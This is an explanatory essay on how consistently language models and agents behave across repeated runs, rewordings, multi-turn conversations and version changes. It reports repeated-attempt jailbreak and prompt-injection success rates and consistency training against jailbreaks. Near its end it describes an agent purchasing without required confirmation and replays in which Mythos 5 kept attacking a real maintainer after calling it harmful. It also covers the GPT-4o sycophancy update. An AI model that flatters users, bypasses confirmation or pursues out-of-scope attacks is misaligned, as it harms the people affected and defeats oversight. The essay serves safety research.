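Larsen estimated how quickly this happens in practice. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model, at least one of the 20 responses was compliant. For these, the median expected number of attempts before the first compliant response was two. But the flip rates imply that in about 55 of the 454 the model complied on every run, so no retries would be needed. The estimate also misses most prompts with a very small chance of compliance, because 20 runs seldom produce a compliant response to them.

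The 64% applies only if the 2% is the risk for a single prompt. If it is an average over many prompts, the result depends on how the risk is spread. For example, if one prompt in 50 always produces harm and the others never do, the average is 2%, and repeating a randomly chosen prompt 50 times leaves the risk at 2%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) analyses the general case. The chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially for any one prompt, but the average over many prompts can shrink much more slowly because the hardest prompts dominate it.

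Anthropic's figures on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, fit this account. For Claude Fable 5, an earlier model, the attack success rate rose about elevenfold, from 0.6% after one attempt to 6.5% after 15. That is less than the 8.6% expected if every attempt had an independent 0.6% chance of success.

Across a whole service, the formula multiplies together each request's own chance of a safe response. Jones and colleagues write the chance of at least one harmful response to n requests as

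1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of request i. With a million requests at one in 100,000 each, a harmful response is almost certain, and the expected number is ten. In practice, a few requests with unusually high probabilities often account for much of the risk, and a small test may not include them.

The researchers therefore measured how the highest elicitation probabilities grew as they tested more requests, and extended the trend. They used 900 requests to forecast the risk across 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that users will send the same kinds of requests as the testers did.

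### What a lower temperature fixes

Lowering the temperature is the simplest safeguard against this kind of variation. The average flip rate across the four models Larsen tested fell from 19.4% at temperature 1 to 7.8% at temperature 0. Numerical differences and judge noise account for the remaining flips.

A lower temperature makes a model produce its most likely decision more consistently, whether or not that decision is safe. Suppose a model refuses one prompt 90% of the time at temperature 1 and another 10% of the time, and that the first token settles the decision. Halving the temperature squares the odds, so 9 to 1 becomes 81 to 1. The model now refuses the first prompt 98.8% of the time and the second 1.2% of the time. Both decisions are more stable, but the average refusal rate across the two prompts is still 50%.

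This helps explain why temperature can have a large effect on flips but a small one on average safety. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested nine models at six temperatures and collected about 322,000 responses. At temperature 1, the decision flip rate reached 53.0% for the most vulnerable models, even where the average attack success rate changed only modestly. Broadwater likewise found that average failure rates barely changed between temperatures 0 and 0.8 for three of four models. For the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, the rate fell from about 8% to 3% as the temperature rose, perhaps because the model produced less gibberish.

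*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) explains that this is because dividing every logit by the same positive number never changes which one is highest. Greedy decoding can also make a model always choose a decision that it would make in only a minority of sampled runs. Suppose "Sure" has a probability of 40%, "Sorry" 35% and "Unfortunately" 25%, and the last two both lead to refusals. At temperature 1 the model refuses in 60% of runs, but under greedy decoding it always complies.

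Changing the preference itself requires changing the logits, for example through standing instructions in a system prompt. When Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 on harmful requests without a system prompt, 94.7% of its responses were harmless. With the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer chat service, the figure was 99.5%. Refusals of legitimate requests on sensitive subjects also rose, from 0% to 0.34%.

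A low temperature also does not protect against changes in wording. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) studied models that decide whether to look up documents before answering. Rewording a query often flipped that decision at every temperature from 0 to 1.

### How many runs a test needs

Larsen tested how often a small number of runs gives the same label as the majority of a larger set. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the majority label from five runs for 98.7% of prompts at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature 1. Three runs matched it for 97.4% of prompts at temperature 0.3 and 94.8% at temperature 1. Larsen therefore recommends one run for greedy decoding, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten for a test that mixes temperatures.

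These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the majority of five includes the runs under test. They also measure only how often a test returns the majority label. If a model refuses a prompt in 80% of runs, a test that returns "refuse" counts as correct even if it never detects the other 20%.

Detecting rare failures takes many more runs, as the formula for repeated attempts shows:

| Chance of a harmful response per run | Chance that three runs include one | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
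|---|---|---|
| 20% | 49% | 14 |
| 5% | 14% | 59 |
| 2% | 6% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2,995 |

A short test can easily miss a serious failure. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a cybersecurity challenge that the institute ran 122 times across several models in 2026. In ten of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Three runs chosen at random from the 122 would have had a 77% chance of including none of those ten.

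Running each of Larsen's 876 prompts 149 times would take about 130,000 responses per model. Broadwater found that estimates of the failure rate settled after 20 to 50 runs per prompt, and suggested stopping once they do. This saves computation on prompts that fail often, but a prompt with a 2% failure rate has a 67% chance of passing all 20 runs, so stopping then would usually record it as safe.

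## Changes of wording, conversation and model version

Exact repeatability applies only when the same request goes to the same model. In ordinary use, people word the same question differently, spread a request over several messages, and return to a product after its model has changed.

### Rewording a question

A change of wording is meaning-preserving if the new question asks for exactly the same information under the same conditions. Changing "What is the capital of Australia?" to "Which city is Australia's capital?" preserves the meaning, but changing it to "What is Australia's main city?" does not, because someone could reasonably answer Sydney. A model with perfect semantic stability gives f(x) = f(T(x)), where f(x) is the model's answer to question x and T is a meaning-preserving change.

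Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) filtered the paraphrases in *Same Question, Different Answers* because changes in meaning can easily distort the results of a study of rewording. GPT-4.1-mini wrote several versions of each question, and they discarded any that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. The same model then checked that each version asked for the same information, and a smaller model checked that the original and the paraphrase implied each other. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the filter on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the dataset.

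The researchers put the questions to 13 models under greedy decoding. SimpleQA and TruthfulQA test factual knowledge, and GSM8K and MATH-500 test mathematics. Average accuracy usually changed by less than five percentage points and never by more than 7.3, but individual answers changed much more. In the table, a mismatch means the label on the answer to the original wording differs from the most common label across all wordings. A conflict means at least two wordings received different labels.

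| Model and test | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, majority of wordings | Questions with a mismatch | Questions with any conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.0% | 93.6% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 75.1% | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 38.4% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B, GSM8K | 62.7% | 60.3% | 17.7% | 47.6% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, TruthfulQA | 16.9% | 16.9% | 23.1% | 39.2% |

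In the last row, accuracy stayed the same while nearly a quarter of the labels changed, because gains and losses cancelled out, as they did in Verma's test of prefix caching. The factual tests had a third label, "not attempted", so not every conflict is between a right and a wrong answer. Qwen 3 1.7B answered only about 1% of SimpleQA questions correctly but had conflicts on 47% of them, so most of those conflicts must be between a wrong answer and no answer.

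Larger models were more consistent, and so were models that reasoned at length before answering, but neither size nor reasoning removed the problem.

Some reported sensitivity to wording comes from rigid scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, which varied the instructions and answer format but not the task. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the traditional method scores a model by the probabilities it gives to the answer options. By that method, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another language model read the full responses and judged whether they matched the correct answer, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points.

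This is a good explanation for the largest swings in average accuracy, but it doesn't account for the changes in individual answers. Hua and colleagues also had people mark the responses to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were all correct or all incorrect, which the researchers take as evidence that templates matter little. By the measure Faghih and colleagues use, the same result is a conflict rate of 27%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the conflict rate was 48%.

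Newer models handle simple rewording well but changes to a question's logical form less well. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) groups reformulations of the same question into families. GPT-5.4 answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but was consistent on only 86.6% of the families. GPT-5.4-mini was equally accurate but consistent on only 60.3% of the families, which rose to 85.4% with high reasoning effort. Putting a sentence into the passive voice, which changes only its surface form, was the easiest reformulation for most models.

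In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), GPT-5.5 and four other models each gave the same moral verdict on at least nine of ten reworded pairs, although ten pairs are too few to estimate a rate. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how models misuse stored memories, found that rewording 50 samples left GPT-5.2's rate of sycophantic failures at 52% and raised one of Gemini 3 Pro's failure rates from 68% to 76%. Because these rates are averages, individual responses could have changed more than the rates did.

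Wording still matters for current models on open-ended tasks. *AlienBench* (2026) asked models to imagine a creature and scored the results for novelty. Across six wordings of the request, the mean score ranged from 3.80 to 6.57 for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 2.13 to 5.07 for GPT-6 Astra. There were only ten responses per wording, so some of that spread is sampling noise.

### Spreading a request over several messages

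People often leave details out of their first message and add them later. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces. One of the originals is an arithmetic problem about a boy who needs 60 snowballs, makes 20 an hour and loses two to melting every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message asks only how long until he is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages supply the numbers one at a time. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

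The tasks covered programming, database queries, calls to software tools, arithmetic, captions for tables, and summaries. Fifteen models attempted the instructions ten times in each of three forms: the original text, a list of all the pieces in one message, and a conversation that spread the pieces over several messages. On average, the models scored 95% as high with the list as with the original, so splitting the instructions lost little information. They scored 39% lower with the conversation than with the original. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, scores fell as soon as the instruction was spread over two messages.

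Laban and colleagues separate this loss into aptitude and unreliability. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of a model's scores on an instruction, which represents a good run. Unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. In conversation, aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%, leaving a gap of about 50 points between good and bad runs of the same task. The models could still do most of the tasks, but they failed far more often.

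The split depends partly on the scoring. In four of the six tasks, each run scores either 0 or 100, so a model that succeeds in eight of ten runs and one that succeeds in two of ten both have an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. Aptitude can therefore stay the same even when the model succeeds much less often.

The pattern also varies with the task. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested ten models on question answering. When the models could retrieve documents, their best results held up in conversation but unreliability rose for all ten. Without retrieval, their best results got worse and unreliability stayed the same.

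Laban and colleagues trace many failures to early guesses. A model that lacks a detail tends to assume one and write a complete answer. When the user later supplies the real detail, the model builds on its earlier answer instead of starting again. The wrong assumption stays in the context, just as an unlucky token does. Performance did not drop in translation, where each new message adds sentences to translate.

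With complete instructions, setting the temperature to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8, but lowering the temperature made little difference in conversation. Unreliability there was still 29.7 points with both the model and the simulated user at temperature zero. One different token in an early reply can change the user's next message and everything after it.

The problem persists in newer models. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), Liu, Zhu and colleagues repeated the four right-or-wrong tasks and revealed the pieces in a logical order. GPT-5.2's average score fell from over 90% to 48.5%, and that of DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, a reasoning model, fell from 94.7% to 60.8%. There has been some progress. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026), GPT-5.2 lost 21 to 35 points of accuracy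 on one multi-turn measure, while GPT-4o lost 45 to 51. On another measure, GPT-5.2 lost at most 2.5 points.

Repeating what the user has already said recovers part of the performance lost when instructions are spread over several messages. GPT-4o scored 93.0 when it received the complete instructions at once and 59.1 when they were spread out. Restating all the earlier messages in each new one raised the lower score to 65.3, and restating them once at the end raised it to 76.6. In real use, however, there is no way to tell in advance which message will be the last.

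Liu and colleagues went further and had a second model, the mediator, rewrite the conversation as one complete request before the assistant answered. This raised GPT-5.2's score from 48.5% to 72.6%. They attribute the original loss to ambiguity and argue that a larger model can't fix it because the conversation lacks the necessary information. That is true of the early turns, but by the last turn in Laban and colleagues' test the user has supplied all the information, and the same information in a single list was enough for nearly full marks.

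### Whether drift levels off

A natural worry is that a model strays a little further with every turn, so that a long enough conversation always goes wrong. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift instead settles at a level that reminders can lower. They measure it by comparing a model's next-token probabilities with those of GPT-4.1, which serves as a reference for behaviour that keeps to the user's goal. The measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The researchers describe its course as

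Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

where Dₜ is the divergence at turn t, g is its systematic tendency to rise or fall, ηₜ is random noise and δₜ is the effect of a reminder. If g is negative when divergence is high and positive when it is low, divergence hovers around an equilibrium, D*.

To estimate D*, they fit a straight line, a + bD, to the change in divergence from one turn to the next. D* is the divergence at which the expected change is zero, which is −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, giving an equilibrium of 20.4. With reminders, the equilibrium fell to 17.6.

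In one of two tasks, a model had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user pushed for a chattier style over eight turns. In the other, models played customers of a shop or an airline, each with a fixed goal. Divergence fluctuated in both tasks but did not keep growing. In the customer task, restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered average divergence by 6% to 12%. Another model rated how well the replies fitted the goal, and its ratings rose from 2.7–2.9 out of 5 to 3.3–3.4.

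The evidence for an equilibrium is weaker than the equations suggest. Reminders raised the equilibrium estimate for Llama 3.1 70B from 14.8 to 15.7. Eight turns also give only seven changes to fit, and several of the slopes are close to −1. A slope of −1 means that the next turn's divergence does not depend on the current turn's, so random fluctuation around a constant would produce the same slope without any force pulling the model back. For Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, the slope was −2.44, which, taken literally, implies that any departure from the equilibrium would change sign and grow by 44% each turn.

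The finding that divergence did not build up over these short conversations is compatible with Laban and colleagues' results, which showed that most of the damage was done by the second message and that splitting the instruction more finely added little. A model can go wrong early and then stay about equally wrong, so a steady level of divergence is not necessarily acceptable. The experiments also used models from 2024 and conversations of about ten turns, which leaves open what happens over hundreds of turns, including persona drift, a gradual departure from the model's trained assistant character.

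### New versions under an old name

The same product name can cover several versions of a model. A developer may train the model further, which changes its weights and can change its logits for any prompt. The developer may also edit the system prompt, which leaves the weights the same but changes the starting context of every new conversation. Users may not know about either change.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such change in unusual detail. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness within a year, all under the same name. An update in April 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

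The cause lay in training. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals determine which responses become more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI's pre-launch tests did not stop the update. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to go ahead.

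The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Within a week, a user of "GPT-4o" could have encountered the old model, the new model, the new model with a changed system prompt, and the old model again. OpenAI put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

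The amended system prompt was an inference-time safeguard. It could take effect within hours because it required no new training, but OpenAI did not consider it sufficient and replaced the model.

### Training a model to ignore the change

Developers can also train a model to ignore particular changes to its prompt through consistency training, which teaches it to treat an altered prompt as it already treats the plain one. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied this to prompts altered by a user's remark in favour of a wrong answer, and to prompts altered by a jailbreak, which is text such as a role-play scenario that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse.

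The first method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), works on the model's output. The model answers the plain prompt, and the researchers then train it to give the same answer to the altered prompt. Because the model generates its own training examples, nobody has to write new ones when the developer's rules change or the model improves.

Their second method, activation consistency training (ACT), uses the final tokens that the plain and altered prompts share. For example, a request with a role-play introduction added still ends in the same words as the plain request. Training minimises the squared distance between the activations on these tokens in the altered prompt and the original model's activations on them in the plain prompt.

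The idea for ACT came from an experiment at inference time. The researchers ran Gemma 2 2B on a plain question, saved its activations, and inserted them while the model processed the same question with a wrong suggestion added. The model then resisted the suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. A deployed system could not normally do this, because it receives only the prompt with the suggestion.

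The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the largest model they trained, with separate training for jailbreaks and sycophancy.

| Test | Before | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks that succeed, ClearHarm | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Jailbreaks that succeed, WildguardTest | 47.2% | 8.4% | 24.0% |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% |
| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |
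| Wrong suggestions resisted | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

BCT prevented most jailbreaks, including some of kinds not in the training data, but about 170 of the 2,040 WildguardTest attacks still worked. The model also refused about 27% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, up from 2%. The researchers chose these requests because they look harmful, so the rate in ordinary use would be lower. They expect that adding similar examples to the training would reduce these refusals.

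Gemini started at 86% on sycophancy and improved only slightly. Gemma 2 27B improved more, from 70.4% to 80.0% with BCT and 82.4% with ACT. These tests used multiple-choice questions in which the user suggested a wrong option, which is a much narrower problem than the emotional validation in the GPT-4o update. The researchers also switched off Gemini's reasoning, so the results may not apply to current models that reason before they answer.

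Consistency training relies on the model responding well to the plain prompt. If the model complies with a harmful request when asked directly, the training would teach it to comply more consistently. For this reason, Irpan and colleagues trained only on requests that the model refused when asked directly but answered when a jailbreak was added.

*Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) applies a similar idea to instructions split across several messages. A copy of the model that sees the whole request acts as teacher for a copy that sees it piece by piece. In conversation, the trained models, which had 3 to 14 billion parameters, reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. Repeating earlier messages recovered much less of the lost performance, although the tests involved different models.

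### What a safeguard would have to detect

A safeguard against sensitivity to wording would have to detect when another phrasing would have led to a different answer. A single response doesn't contain that information, so the system has to generate paraphrases, answer each one and compare the answers, which takes several times the usual computation.

Faghih and colleagues tested a version that uses less compute, in which the model writes paraphrases and then gives one answer with all of them in its context. On SimpleQA, this raised the share of correct answers for six of seven models, but often because the models attempted more questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. GPT-4.1's correct answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8%, with almost no change in its wrong answers.

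A monitor that is a language model can have the same weakness. *JudgeSense* (2026) warns that a model judge can agree well with people on average and still reverse its verdict on individual items when its instructions change. In a small test in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under two equivalent sets of instructions on eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on seven.

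In a conversation, the safeguard would have to find assumptions in the model's answer that the user never stated or has since corrected. It needs the whole history to do this, because a reply based on a wrong assumption can look sensible next to the latest message. A filter for harmful content would miss an error such as a wrong number of hours for making snowballs, because the error is not dangerous.

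A change of version may not be detectable in any single response. One flattering reply could have come from either version of GPT-4o, so a safeguard would have to compare how often each version flatters users on the same set of prompts. It would need about 700 independent responses from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15% at the usual 5% significance level. It would also have to measure sycophancy, which OpenAI's launch tests did not.

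## Long reasoning and tasks with many steps

An agent (a model that uses tools to carry out a task) may take hundreds of steps before a person looks at the result. Each step starts from the results of earlier ones, so a mistake at step 10 is still in the context at step 90, along with everything the agent has built on it. Mistakes carry forward in the same way in a long chain of reasoning.

### How errors accumulate

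Suppose a task has 100 steps, a model gets each one right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Over 200 steps it is about 13%. Raising the success rate per step to 99.9% makes the chance of completing 100 steps about 90%, so a small improvement in each step makes a large difference to a long task.

In practice, an agent can fix many of its mistakes when a failed test or an error message reveals them. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step while it is on track, and a fixed chance of recovering at each step once it has gone wrong.

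| Chance of recovery per step | On track after 100 steps | On track after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 57% | 50% |
| 10% | 91% | 91% |

If r is the chance of recovery, the share of runs on track settles at r / (r + 0.01). Even a modest chance of recovery stops the decline and produces an equilibrium much like the one Dongre and colleagues looked for in conversations. But this works only if the agent can detect the mistake. Wrong assumptions about what the user wanted are harder to detect than crashes because they usually don't produce an error message.

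Correlation between errors also changes the result. Suppose that every step works in 90% of runs, and that each step has a 10% chance of failing in the other 10%. The average failure rate is still 1% per step, but about 90% of runs now finish without a mistake because the failures are concentrated in the remaining runs. Correlation can also make recovery harder. If an agent checks its work using the same wrong assumption that caused the mistake, the check will probably pass.

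The 37% figure is therefore a useful warning but a poor forecast, because the success rate of a long task depends not only on the success rate per step but also on how errors cluster and how often the agent repairs them.

### Separating consistent errors from inconsistent ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models' errors become less consistent as tasks get longer. They split error into two parts:

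error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average output and the correct one, and variance is the spread of its outputs around that average. In classical statistics, the average usually covers many models trained on different data. Here the model is fixed, and the average covers repeated runs of the same task. Error-incoherence is the fraction of the error that comes from variance:

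error-incoherence = total variance / total error

The simplest case is a test that a model either passes (1) or fails (0). If it passes in a fraction p of runs, its average score is p and the target is 1. The squared bias is (1 − p)², the variance is p(1 − p), and the two add to 1 − p, the failure rate. For p = 0.8, these are 0.04, 0.16 and 0.2, so error-incoherence is 0.16 / 0.2, or 0.8.

For a single test, error-incoherence is therefore the pass rate. Over many tests, it is the chance that a new run would pass a test picked at random from all the recorded failures. In the earlier example of two agents that each complete half of ten tasks, the agent that always fails the same five has an error-incoherence of 0, so trying again doesn't help it. The agent with an even chance on every task has an error-incoherence of 0.5, and trying again does help.

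The researchers used this kind of scoring for SWE-bench, a set of real software problems in which unit tests check an agent's code. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version based on probabilities:

average cross-entropy = D(y ‖ f̄) + average of D(f̄ ‖ f)

Here y is the distribution that puts all its probability on the correct answer, f is the model's distribution in one run, f̄ is a type of average over runs, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term corresponds to squared bias and the second to variance. Two other common ways of splitting the error gave qualitatively similar results.

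### Reasoning length, difficulty and model size

The multiple-choice questions came from GPQA and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A third set covered behaviour relevant to AI risk, such as whether a model would want to avoid being shut down. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, and they usually answered each question at least 30 times. These models were current in summer 2025, so the results may not apply to models from late 2026.

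The most consistent finding is that error-incoherence rises with length. It was higher in groups of questions that a model reasoned about for longer, and on SWE-bench it rose with the number of actions. Because longer reasoning also goes with harder questions, the researchers then compared runs of the same question, splitting them at the median length. Error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer group, although accuracy was about the same.

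This comparison controls for question difficulty, but it does not prove that extra reasoning causes inconsistency. For some questions, a short argument may lead to only one answer, while longer arguments can lead to several. A run that has already gone wrong may also take more steps because the agent is trying to recover.

In the Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. As model size increased, errors became more consistent on easy MMLU questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

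A separate experiment tested the effect of model size on a task with a known goal. The researchers trained small networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Each network then continued from its own previous predictions. Larger networks ended closer to the lowest point, but bias fell much faster than variance as size increased. The researchers interpret this to mean that, as networks grow, they learn the right objective sooner than they learn to follow it reliably over many steps.

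They also tested two ways of reducing inconsistency. A larger reasoning budget, which lets a model think for longer, slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, but this effect was much smaller than the difference between naturally long and short runs. Averaging several answers worked better. With o4-mini on GPQA, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. If bias and variance each make up half of the error, averaging four answers cuts variance to a quarter and lowers error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2. Majority voting uses the same principle, and neither averaging nor voting corrects an error that the model makes every time.

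### What inconsistent errors say about goals

Hägele and colleagues argued that advanced AI's failures on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal that nobody intended.

*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post on the LessWrong forum, objects that the measure provides little information about goals. Because error-incoherence is a ratio, it can be high when the total error is tiny. A very capable model with almost no bias and slightly more variance would score as highly incoherent but could still pursue a harmful goal effectively. A broken model that always gives the same answer would score as perfectly coherent. The ratio also does not measure what "incoherent" suggests in ordinary English, a confused agent that works against itself.

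The post also disputes the link between bias and intention. In the imitation experiment, small networks had high bias because they couldn't do the task, not because they had a different goal. The post argues that larger models were equally or more consistent in most experiments, and that the paper emphasised the exceptions. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, error-incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest group.

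In a reply below the post, one of the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The researcher also accepted that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence. *The Hot Mess of AI* used "incoherence" in its conference abstract and changed it to "error-incoherence" in a later version. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between error-incoherence and model intelligence "inconsistent" and describe the effect of task length as their most robust finding.

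The criticism is right about goals. A model that skilfully pursued an unwanted goal in 30% of runs would have an error-incoherence of 0.7 on that task, the same as a model that blundered in 30% of runs. But the measure does indicate how much repeated attempts could help, which matters more for a safeguard against unstable outputs.

### Agents over repeated runs

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, these chances are 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pᵏ respectively. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test several solutions and keep one that works, while pass^k suits a company whose agent must handle every refund correctly.

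The table compares two agents that each succeed in 90% of runs. Consistency is the (2p − 1)² measure from Rabanser and colleagues, averaged over tasks.

| Agent | Pass@5 | Pass^5 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always completes the same nine tasks in ten | 90% | 90% | 1.00 |
| Has a 90% chance on every task | Over 99.9% | 59% | 0.64 |

Rabanser and colleagues measured this kind of reliability in 15 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that involves web browsing and files, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, where they could issue refunds or change bookings. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.

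Consistency was low for all the models, and the newest ones did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Agents that could complete a task often did not complete it on every run, so pass^k was lower than pass@k. They tended to choose similar kinds of action across runs but in a different order. Token use and computing time also varied widely, especially on GAIA. Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only slightly even as accuracy rose.

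Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, so their runs differ more. The formula may also explain part of the result. It gives a score of 1 to a task that an agent fails every time, so a weak model can be very consistent without being useful.

Measuring consistency over five runs also makes agents look more consistent than they are. If an agent has an even chance of succeeding at a task, its true consistency is 0, but five runs can never split evenly, and the expected score is 0.2. Running agents at temperature zero may also hide variation that would appear at the settings people normally use.

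The agents did recover well from tool and connection faults. When the researchers introduced these with a probability of 20%, most models' success rates barely fell. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble for many models. This fits the distinction between visible and invisible mistakes, because an agent can see that a connection has failed and try again, but it gets no such signal when it misreads an instruction.

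The tasks in both benchmarks are fairly short. Rabanser and colleagues list how errors grow over sessions of several hours or days as an open question, so multiplying success rates is not a sound way to extend their results to such sessions.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Repetition corrects inconsistent errors only if every attempt can start from the same state. A model can answer a science question 32 times without changing anything, but an agent that repeats a payment sends the money again each time. Hägele and colleagues consider their own averaging result impractical for most agents because the state of the world usually can't be reset.

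One way around this is to repeat the decision instead of the action. The software could ask the model for five proposed commands and run one only if they agree. But all five would come from the same context. If an earlier step has led the agent to treat the production database as a disposable copy, it may propose deleting the database every time.

The alternative is to check each action after the model proposes it and before it is carried out. Ordinary access controls can deny an agent permission to delete the database. A sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, lets the agent try a command without affecting anything outside it. Restoring a snapshot taken beforehand can undo some otherwise irreversible actions, although it can't recall a sent email. For the remaining actions, the software can hold the command until a person or a monitor approves it.

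If an agent takes 100 irreversible actions, each with a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful action is 63% without a check. A check that catches 90% of harmful actions, independently each time, reduces this to 9.5%. If it also stops 5% of harmless actions, it will interrupt the agent unnecessarily about five times. These figures are illustrative, and the assumption of independence is optimistic because a monitor that misses a harmful command once may miss it every time.

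Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter reliability requirements for agents that act without human review. They argue that an agent with an unpredictable 10% failure rate can still be a useful assistant if a person approves its work, but may be unacceptable if it acts alone. Their experiments used a single agent design for each benchmark, so they don't measure how much approval helps. They also cite a case in which OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the required user confirmation. A confirmation step protects the user only if the agent cannot bypass it.

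### Replays of a security incident

AISI's cybersecurity incident of July 2026 shows how much an agent's most serious failures can vary between runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), agents acted against real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5 (21%) and in one of 79 runs with all the other models combined. Internet access was on and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses for its general-release models were off, so the 21% rate describes Claude Mythos 5 without those safeguards.

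In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to attack a software maintainer unconnected with the test. AISI reported that no real-world harm resulted. A 21% failure rate on one task gives an error-incoherence of 0.79 under the pass-or-fail formula. But the agent in the most serious run pursued its plan over many steps, so a failure that varies greatly between runs can still persist within one.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) describes replays of that run in a simulation with no internet access, again with cyber safeguards off. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary, because the full text would not fit in the model's context. The researchers edited the summary from just before the attack and let the agent continue.

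The edits inserted up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person and not part of the exercise. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually described an attack as harmful and out of scope when asked directly. It still continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 edits.

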